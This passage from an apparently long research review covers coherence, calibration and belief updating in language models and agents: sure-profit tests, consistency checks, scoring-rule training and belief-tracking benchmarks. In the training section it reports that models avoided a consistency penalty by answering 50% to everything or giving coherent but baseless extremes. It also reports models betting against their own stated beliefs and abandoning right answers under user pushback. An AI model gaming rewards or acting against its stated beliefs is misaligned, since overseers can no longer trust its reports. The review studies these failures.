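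The models' Brier scores fall in a narrow range largely because next-day returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave each range of returns its long-run frequency every day would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' scores, and hardly anyone can do much better. Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is also mathematical. Mistral's forecasts were on average 0.2 away from coherence, so by Predd and colleagues' theorem, repairing them would lower the total squared error by at least 0.2², or 0.04, which is about 0.003 for each of the 14 forecasts.

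Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar tested this with GPT-OSS-120B by adding notes from the person asking. A note that she had had coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Notes that she felt optimistic, or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased the sure profit most, up to about tenfold. A real news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, but a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made them more coherent.

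Asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence. The model could therefore make its probabilities coherent when it gave them together, which suggests that its separate answers did not come from one stored set of probabilities. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

None of this requires knowing how the stock actually moved. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar.

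### Adding up over a hidden cause

A model can pass simple checks and still contradict itself when it has to reason about something it can't see. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this with seven models. In one of his problems, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's record. Take one of them, the Vigoum Gazette. By the law of total probability,

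P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

With the correct numbers, this is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of the five probabilities in a separate session, then compared the model's direct answer for the plant's closing with the sum calculated from its other four answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

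A gap may be mere noise. If three wordings of the same problem give gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable, and averaging over wordings would fix it. If all three give 0.3, its judgments really conflict. Potash estimated the noise from how much the gaps varied between wordings, then calculated

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction removes the noise that is left in an average of three.

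| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

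Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but more of Gemini's persists when the wording changes, so asking Gemini again would help less. The intervals overlap a good deal because only 83 cases had three wordings. DeepSeek was almost exact on most problems and far off on a few, so its persistent gap, a root mean square that gives large gaps extra weight, is larger than its average gap.

These errors have no common direction, unlike those Zhu and Griffiths found in older models. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its sums, and Haiku's tended to be higher. Most of the persistent gap varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove it.

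The average gap was below 0.06 for every model when the synthetic problems stated all the numbers, which made them plain calculations. It reached 0.80 for Haiku when the problem described the sources only in words and linked several claims. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. A model also didn't become more coherent on a problem when one wording happened to prompt more reasoning than another.

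### What a contradiction says about accuracy

In every model Potash tested, problems with larger gaps between the two answers also had larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this pattern is mathematically necessary, because if two answers to the same question are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the truth.

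A large gap between the sum and the direct answer is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Among Gemini's most inconsistent cases, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time, compared with 28% among Haiku's. Across all the problems, no model's sums were closer than its direct answers more than half the time.

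Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a much sharper contrast between Jev and Laya, two systems that sort text into categories and give each category a probability. On one dataset, each system either chose directly among 150 kinds of user request or gave probabilities for ten broad topics and for the requests within each topic, which were then multiplied. The two-step method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. On another dataset, it raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but also increased Laya's calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124, meaning that Laya's confidence became a worse guide to whether it had picked the right category.

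### Consistency checks on forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) examined whether consistency could stand in for accuracy when outcomes are years away. They wrote ten checks, including that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and that P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(A and B). They applied the checks to models from 2024, using questions that had already resolved, and compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score.

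The check on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best. The correlation between its violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that contradicted themselves more on the news questions were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass some checks by answering 50% to everything. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, and it gives the same answer to two wordings of the same question. This forecaster fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. That may be one reason the conditional check works better. The correlations don't show that consistency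 makes a forecaster accurate, since better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

A more direct test is to correct inconsistencies in the forecasts and see whether the forecasts improve. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions, finds the consistent set of probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit its answers, and returns that set's probability for the original question. When they ran it on GPT-4o mini with a few of the checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

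This doesn't contradict Predd and colleagues' theorem, because the gain it guarantees is often tiny. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, moving these to 45% and 55% lowers the total squared error by 0.005. The guarantee also doesn't cover either forecast alone, and the system keeps only one. In effect, the system averages the model's probability for the event with one minus its probability for the opposite. If the model handles negated questions badly, this averaging makes the forecast worse.

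AI forecasters have become far more accurate since those tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

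In other comparisons, AI systems match or outperform human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with people with outstanding forecasting records. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

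Many leading systems combine several models and gather their own data, so their results don't show that any one model's answers are coherent. AI systems may also still be weaker on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse when asked how likely one event would be if another happened.

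### Is stated confidence too high?

Calibration tests of language models usually assess a model's confidence in its own answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when simply asked for a percentage, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may add to this overconfidence. In the comparison of 30 models, instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence without being reliably better calibrated.

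*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model trained to answer open-ended questions about future events. The model stated about 50% confidence on average but was right about 37% of the time. Most of this overconfidence came from answers with high stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of around 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time.

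The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer would be correct. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. The error was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

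Yet the probe was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With either signal, a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. In terms of the Brier score's two components, the probe had better calibration but about the same refinement.

This kind of miscalibration can often be corrected without looking inside the model, by recording how often its answers are right at each stated confidence and reading "93%" as 70% if that is the observed rate. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on past outcomes, while the stated probabilities had not been corrected in this way. In a separate test on competition mathematics, using a model trained for calibration, corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than a probe (0.125 against 0.143).

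GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, provides better evidence of unreported knowledge. A probe lowered its calibration error from 0.255 to 0.102 and separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. That advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed a probability. Adjusting the stated probabilities without changing their order could not have produced this better separation.

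A model's written reasoning may also have little effect on its stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning first. It stated almost the same confidence on each question as when it reasoned (rank correlation 0.90), and its accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points lower.

### Paying for honest confidence

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and reward only correctness, so a confident mistake is penalized no more than a hesitant one. Sarfati and colleagues note that this training can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves.

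One remedy is to train the model with a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, in which the model gives both an answer and a confidence, and the reward includes a Brier score for the confidence. For example, the reward could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 when the model states 100% confidence and 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 when it states 60%.

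The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Training for accuracy and calibration at once may be difficult, because a change to the network that improves accuracy can worsen calibration. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, therefore trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. Sarfati and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested the trained model on competition mathematics unlike its training problems. The lowest calibration error they could get from the trained model's outputs was 0.125, compared with 0.270 for the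 original model. The two figures come from different confidence signals, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

A reward of this kind scores each answer separately, so it does not directly encourage consistency among answers to related questions.

### Training for consistency

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how ordinary training on text can lead a model to give different probabilities for two wordings of the same question. Suppose two authors each wrote half of a model's training text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. If the believer wrote 75% of the text in one style and 25% of the text in another, a perfect predictor of the text will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in the first style and 0.25 in the second. A bettor trading at those prices can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 25 cents, sell an identical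 one for 75 cents, and keep 50 cents whether or not the claim is true.

The predictor's probabilities are coherent within each style, and it correctly learned that style was evidence about the author. But the way a user phrases a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not remove the disagreement between the predictor's answers in the two styles, because training never compares those answers.

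Some proposals would add such a comparison. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the largest sure profit as a training signal for a whole set of forecasts. Potash describes Scientist AI, a system planned by the research organisation LawZero. Its predictor would learn to approximate Bayesian posteriors, with a penalty for giving inconsistent probabilities to hidden explanations.

Dragonevskiy trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge statements whose truth was known, and reduced its reward whenever a bettor could make a sure profit from its answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in a Russian and an English format. After training, the typical sure profit on new statement–negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked.

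However, the models from two of the four runs did no better than chance on questions that required combining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two ways in which a model could avoid the penalty without learning anything. It could assign every statement a probability of 50%, or give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

He then added a Brier penalty on statements of known truth, which mostly fixed this. Eight of ten new runs met his standard for stability, and the sure profit on negations fell to 0.0015. The models became much more consistent, but their accuracy on new facts hardly changed. It was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs.

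Using only the Brier penalty made the probabilities of statements and their negations more consistent, but it did not reduce disagreements between the two formats. The average sure profit from those disagreements was 0.116 with neither penalty and 0.137 with only the Brier penalty. Adding the betting penalty reduced it to 0.041.

The method worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on yes-or-no facts, which is about chance, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. The original 7-billion-parameter model also shows why measuring coherence alone is not enough. Its typical sure profit within a single format was close to zero, but it was nearly certain of almost every answer, including answers about invented objects.

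Dragonevskiy also tried replacing the smaller model's answers with the nearest coherent ones, without training the model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statement–negation pairs but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that presented the same question in two formats. As with Paleka and colleagues' forecasters, making two answers agree helps only if the better answer has enough influence on the result.

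Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary keep inventing new checks that the model is likely to fail. This would catch a model that assigns 50% to everything, but not one like the forecaster that was certain that every stock would rise 150%, because that kind of mistake can be found only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

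## How language model agents update beliefs and act on them

A language model can give consistent probabilities at one moment and still update them poorly when it learns something. A model working as an agent, which takes actions and reads the results over many turns, also has to act on its probabilities. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025 and often on small ones, so the results may not hold for later models.

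### Updates and the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, check a model's updates against Bayes' rule using only probabilities from the model itself. In one example, a speaker's favourite author may be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The priors and posteriors are the model's probabilities for each name, and the likelihoods are its probabilities for the words of the evidence when they follow each name. For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

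expected update = ln( P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) )

observed update = ln( P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ) − ln( P(c₁) / P(c₂) )

Under Bayes' rule, the change in log odds equals the log of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model considers Shakespeare three times as probable as Austen, but gives the evidence four times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The odds should move from 3:1 for Shakespeare to 4:3 for Austen, an update of ln 4, or 1.39. If they move only to 3:2 for Shakespeare, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69.

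The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 comparisons for models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023), Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 (all 2024) families. The models had up to 14.8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen, and correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

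A correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved its beliefs a third as far as it should would still get a perfect score of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also fitted a line relating the observed updates to the expected ones. Its slope would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian, but was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models they list. Random scatter flattens such a line, but it doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because dividing each slope by the correlation shows that the observed updates varied only 50% to 74% as much as the expected ones.

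Word order may also matter, because the likelihood comes from text that names the author first and the posterior from text that gives the preference first. People may write these two kinds of text in different circumstances, so even a perfect predictor of text could fail this test, as in Dragonevskiy's example with two writing styles.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned models, five from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash). Each model saw some of a patient's measurements and answered with one letter to say whether the patient had diabetes, then saw the rest and answered again. The researchers took the probability the model gave the letter as its credence. They compared the second credence with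 the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

The mean squared gap was 0.06 for Llama, which corresponds to about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, equivalent to 50 points. (Pal and colleagues also give 30% as the largest average difference. Both figures can be right if most gaps were either very small or close to 100 points.)

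In every model except GPT-4o, the second credence predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although the model had more information by then. The credence calculated by Bayes' rule predicted it better than the model's own second credence, so the likelihoods contained useful information that the second credence didn't reflect. The models had to answer with a single letter, and might have done better if they could have written out their reasoning.

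Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, updated its beliefs too much at poker, unlike the models that Imran and colleagues tested, which updated too little. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared its beliefs about an opponent's hand with exact Bayesian ones. Its updates were three to six times too large, and it gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Shrinking every update by the same factor would not fix this, because the size of the updates had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (r about 0.06).

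### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

The martingale property offers a test that needs no likelihoods. The December 2025 paper *Martingale Score* fits a line to a model's beliefs across many questions:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The slope M is the score. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 relative to one that starts at 0.1. A positive slope means the model's reasoning tends to reinforce its first opinion, which the researchers call entrenchment. A negative slope means the model overcorrects, moving high beliefs down relative to low ones.

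The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, all from 2024 or 2025. The models forecast events, discussed contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o scored the belief expressed in each step of their written reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1.

When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged about 0.04 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.10 for contested opinions and 0.06 for paper decisions. The paper gives 0.086 for paper decisions, which is the average of the absolute values. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

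The three negative slopes are odd because they all came from paper decisions in which the model was prompted to stick to its prior belief.

Random errors in GPT-4o's scores can't easily explain the positive slopes. If a score for the prior is too high by chance, the next score will usually be lower, which lowers the slope. But writing style might explain some of the positive slopes. A model that opens with a hedged sentence and ends with a firm one would look entrenched even if its opinion never changed. A positive slope could also reflect an improvement, if the first opinions were too cautious and further thought corrected them.

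The forecasting results count against this more charitable interpretation, because setups with steeper slopes also had worse Brier scores. Models reasoning alone scored slightly better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, when the slope was near zero, and worse than 0.25 when it was 0.04. However, some of these setups included an instruction to favour the model's prior, and the researchers found no such link for paper decisions.

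*From Drift to Coherence*, from June 2026, measures how a model's beliefs change when it reads its own answers. The model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Write θₙ for the probabilities it gives the options after n answers. The martingale property requires that, for any number k of further answers,

average of θₙ₊ₖ, given the first n answers = θₙ

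The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and OLMo-3-7B (2025). In their main example, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

A settled average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, and even a model with the full property can become confident without evidence. Suppose an agent starts with an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball, each colour representing one of two possible answers. At each step, it gives each answer a probability equal to that colour's share of the balls, picks an answer at random using those probabilities, and adds a ball of that colour. Its probabilities have the martingale property, yet one time in five it ends up more than 90% sure of one of the answers.

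One remedy is to sample a few answers separately from the model in the ordinary way and put them in the prompt as "seeds". Another is to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities match its later ones. Both reduced the drift, but their effect on calibration was mixed. On a commonsense quiz, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly and 50% in the repeated format. Five seeds brought its accuracy back to 78%, but its calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 when asked directly. Adding fine-tuning to the seeds lowered the error to 0.067.

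### Holding a belief, revising it and ignoring noise

The Martingale Score can't distinguish a model that missed important evidence from one that reacted to irrelevant remarks. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests these failures separately, using puzzles in which a program can work out the right belief after every turn.

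In Rule Discovery, a hidden rule labels triples of numbers "yes" or "no", and the model has to list every candidate rule that still fits. For example, if the triple 3, 8, 1 gets a "yes", "ascending order" is ruled out but "sum greater than 10" remains. In Circuit Diagnosis, the candidates are faults such as a dead battery, and the evidence is a series of meter readings.

This is learning by elimination, except that a later message may correct an earlier observation. The model then has to restore candidates it wrongly eliminated, so it must keep the evidence as well as the list of remaining candidates.

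Xu and colleagues count a Failed Stay when new evidence is redundant but the model doesn't keep the right list. In a Failed Update, a correction changes the right list and the model doesn't arrive at the new one. In a Failed Isolation, the model gets the right list from clean evidence but loses it when someone adds irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, agreement with the model's answer or time pressure. Appeals to authority were the most harmful.

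They then trained two small models by reinforcement learning. The reward was the number of candidate rules on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. If the correct list has four rules and the model names three of them plus a wrong one, it earns 3/5. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, before and after training.

| Task and failure | Before training | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
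|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: Failed Stay | 47% | 6% | 31% |
| Rules: Failed Update | 60% | 8% | 34% |
| Rules: Failed Isolation | 84% | 19% | 42% |
| Circuits: Failed Stay | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| Circuits: Failed Update | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Circuits: Failed Isolation | 95% | 16% | 35% |

Training also lowered the failure rates of the older Qwen2.5-7B, which had been at least 97% on every measure. Instructing the models to track the evidence carefully helped much less than training did, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of Failed Updates on rules from 60% to 69%.

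These rates make the models look more error-prone than they typically are, because an item counts as failed if any of several attempts goes wrong. For instance, with five independent attempts per item, a model that erred on 17% of attempts would fail about 60% of items.

The training examples contained no irrelevant text, and the models also improved on the other task, so they seem to have learned something more general than ignoring particular distractions. But in both tasks the evidence is clearly marked, and it is reliable unless a message corrects it. In a real conversation, a user's annoyance may be a good sign that the model has misunderstood, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out such signals could become less responsive.

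They trained only small models. Three larger ones, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, also made substantial errors on 135 rule puzzles with irrelevant text, but those errors don't show how the larger models would respond to the training.

Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the candidates. An untrained model sometimes ranked a correct candidate first but left it off its list. Training made this mismatch less common.

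### Betting against a stated belief

Pal and colleagues looked for a similar gap between belief and action. They asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from Metaculus, then showed them market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. If a model's probability for an event is 60% and the market's is 45%, the model should bet that the event will happen. To maximize the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) of that money, or about 27%.

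No model chose the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets than not betting would have been. Every model except Gemma chose the right side when betting on a fair coin at unfair odds, so difficulty with betting itself doesn't explain these results.

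The market odds may explain some of it, because they are evidence the models hadn't seen when they stated their beliefs. A model that deferred completely to the market would have no reason to prefer either side, but the instructions still required a bet. However, bets made with two different goals mostly agreed in direction, so the models weren't choosing sides at random. They may have been acting on a different estimate from the one they had stated.

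Good calibration did not predict consistent betting. Pal and colleagues ranked the models by calibration and by how close their bets came to the best ones for their beliefs. The rank correlations were −0.46 and −0.25 when the researchers read beliefs from the probabilities of the answer letters, and 0.25 and 0.11 when the models stated their beliefs in words. With only seven models, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 or larger, positive or negative, to be unlikely by chance, so none of these shows a link.

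On the diabetes task, calibration and agreement with Bayes' rule had a correlation of 0.96. This is partly expected because both measures use the same one-letter answers. A model that gives extreme probabilities will tend to do badly on both.

In another test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident in it. Pal and colleagues measured this as the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a model's confidence and how often it kept its answer. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

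But GPT-4o was not clearly the better model to argue with. It kept 77% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while Gemini kept 61% and 27%. Gemini gave up more right answers, but its willingness to change depended more on whether it was wrong. (This wasn't true on graduate-level science questions, where it kept wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.)

Training an agent to have accurate beliefs may not be enough to make it act on them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a baseline method in which an agent writes down its beliefs before each action. A judge model rewards the agent when these beliefs reflect the latest observation and match the true hidden state. This part of the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent then acts on what it wrote.

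### The cost of checking

An agent that is unsure of something can often gather more information before it acts. In the tiger problem, the agent can calculate when it is worth listening for another growl. Language model agents often follow a fixed procedure instead. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT Deep Research, which always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches.

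Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built a system called EnvProbe to decide which beliefs an agent should check. The agent stores its beliefs as separate fields, such as whether a door is locked or a tool is available, and these facts can change during the task. A check reveals the true value of one field but uses up a step. EnvProbe gives each field a score:

priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + reported uncertainty

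If the highest-scoring field passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent checks that field and plans again. Choosing fields by uncertainty alone would work poorly, because the agent would never find mistakes in beliefs it was confident about.

All the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On tasks with tools that depend on one another, the agent's final beliefs were right 43.1% of the time with EnvProbe and 31.3% with checks at regular intervals. Leaving uncertainty out of EnvProbe's score raised belief accuracy to 48.8%, but the agent then completed only 8.2% of its tasks, compared with 20.5% with the full score.

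Song and Cai show the conflict as a trade-off curve. They plot each checking policy's final belief accuracy against its task success rate, and keep only the policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Among the remaining policies, those with more accurate beliefs have lower task success.

They also prove a limit on success. Suppose an agent has H steps, spends P of them on checks and needs K effective actions to finish. If each action has at most a chance η of being effective, then

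chance of success ≤ η × (H − P) / K

With 20 steps, six effective actions needed and η = 0.5, the limit falls below 100% only when the agent makes more than eight checks, and each check beyond eight lowers it by about 8 percentage points. The formula treats η as fixed, but a useful check should raise η, because an agent that knows which tools work wastes fewer actions. On spatial tasks, a policy that used only importance and relevance beat all the baselines on both accuracy and success.

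Lost steps may not explain the drop from 20.5% to 8.2%. Removing uncertainty from the sum can only lower a field's priority, so if the threshold stayed the same, the agent would probably make fewer checks and have more steps left for the task.

Song and Cai conclude that EnvProbe beats an agent that makes no checks, but the only result they give for such an agent is 38.7% accuracy on spatial tasks, where EnvProbe reached 34.1%. On the tool tasks, they counted no checks that corrected a wrong belief, which they attribute to a limitation in the scoring. They also report two different accuracies, 35.2% and 30.3%, for the same uncertainty-based policy on spatial tasks. The experiment illustrates the trade-off well, but it doesn't establish that EnvProbe's checks were worth making.

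Agents can also fail to learn that asking informative questions is useful. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) finds that if an agent updates its beliefs badly, even a very informative question earns it little extra reward, so training does little to reinforce such questions. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues describe how an agent whose beliefs drift away from the facts starts to repeat itself and take uninformative actions, and the errors build up.

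### Writing beliefs down

Some agents keep their beliefs in an explicit record that people can inspect. In *ABBEL*, an agent updates a written summary after each observation and chooses its next action based on the summary alone. This keeps the text short, but in some environments the agents did worse because they dropped useful information or updated the summary incorrectly. A summary works like a belief state only if it retains everything that matters for later decisions.

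*Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains an agent's beliefs and actions together, and marks as unknown anything the agent hasn't yet seen. Its agents completed 79.3% of tasks in three text games, and 75.3% when the researchers removed the rewards for accurate and up-to-date beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) stores beliefs outside the language model, as a probability distribution over the environment's hidden states.

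Taking the update out of the model also lets a designer set how far the agent follows new evidence. In Yang, Flechtner and colleagues' *Belief Engine* (2026), a language model extracts arguments from a debate, and a separate formula adds up their effects on the log-odds of a claim:

log-odds = sum over arguments of ± ln(1 + strength × weight)

Arguments for the claim count as positive and arguments against it as negative. The agent's initial arguments get one weight, called anchoring, and later ones get another, called uptake. Suppose an agent starts with one argument for a claim and then hears one against it, both of strength 0.8. With anchoring at 1 and uptake at 0.25, the odds in favor of the claim are 1.8 to 1.2, a credence of 0.6. With both weights at 1, the arguments cancel and the credence is 0.5.

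The formula makes the agent's resistance to changing its beliefs explicit and adjustable, but it doesn't show how resistant the agent should be. The resulting credence may not be calibrated, because the strengths are ratings of argument quality, not likelihoods.

*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests its beliefs by making predictions. The agent tries to improve the memory, tools and instructions in the program around a fixed language model. Its environment is how the model's performance on a set of tasks depends on that program.

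The agent keeps a document with a list of beliefs. Each entry contains a claim that evidence could refute, the conditions under which it applies, a confidence from 0 to 1, the evidence for and against it, and roughly how many failures it explains. The list starts empty. In each round, the agent

1. chooses a change to the program, either to test an uncertain belief or to use a well-supported one;
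2. writes down which belief is at stake and which tasks should improve;
3. runs the changed program and compares the results with the prediction;
4. adds, revises, merges or removes beliefs, while a separate history keeps the refuted ones.

In one run, the agent came to believe that the model was losing track of evidence in long histories. It predicted that answering from a short summary would raise the success rate on such tasks by at least 10 percentage points. The change fixed five tasks but broke four others, because it also replaced correct answers. The agent then used the summary only when the model had given no usable answer. This fixed five more tasks and broke none, raising the success rate on the 40 training tasks from 45% to 57.5%.

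The written prediction also helps the agent avoid updating its beliefs because of chance results. In another run, the score changed after an edit, but the records showed no sign that the new feature had operated, so the agent did not change the belief that had motivated the edit.

These experiments used newer models than most of the other experiments did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash or MiniMax-M3 did the tasks, and Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K2.7 or GPT-5.6 edited the programs. On tasks the editing agent had not seen, programs developed with the belief list scored 2 to 15 percentage points higher than those developed without it on all five benchmarks. However, each comparison used one run per method. When Chen and colleagues ran three shorter trials per method on one benchmark, training success averaged 46.7% with the belief list, 43.0% without it and 42.7% with free-form notes, and the ranges overlapped.

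They also tested whether the content of the list mattered by having a fresh model predict which kinds of question each program change would help. The model predicted 54% of the improvements with the real list, 46% with a copy whose conclusions they had falsified, and 44% with no list. The order was the same in all four runs they examined, but the lowest p-value four runs can give is 0.125, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

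The confidences in the list are the agent's own judgments, and Chen and colleagues don't treat them as calibrated probabilities. The agent checks whether the improvements it predicted happened, but it doesn't score the confidences with a proper scoring rule.

The method also assumes that the environment stays the same during a run. After the run, Chen and colleagues tested the programs with a different model, GPT-5.6-luna, doing the tasks. The program developed with the belief list still did best on general research questions. On 372 tasks in simulated phone apps, however, it succeeded 51.6% of the time at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 68.5% for the program developed without the list. The belief-list program fed all of the model's notes back to it at every turn, which had worked with the original model. The new model wrote much longer notes, exceeded its context limit and returned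 nothing on 99 of the tasks.
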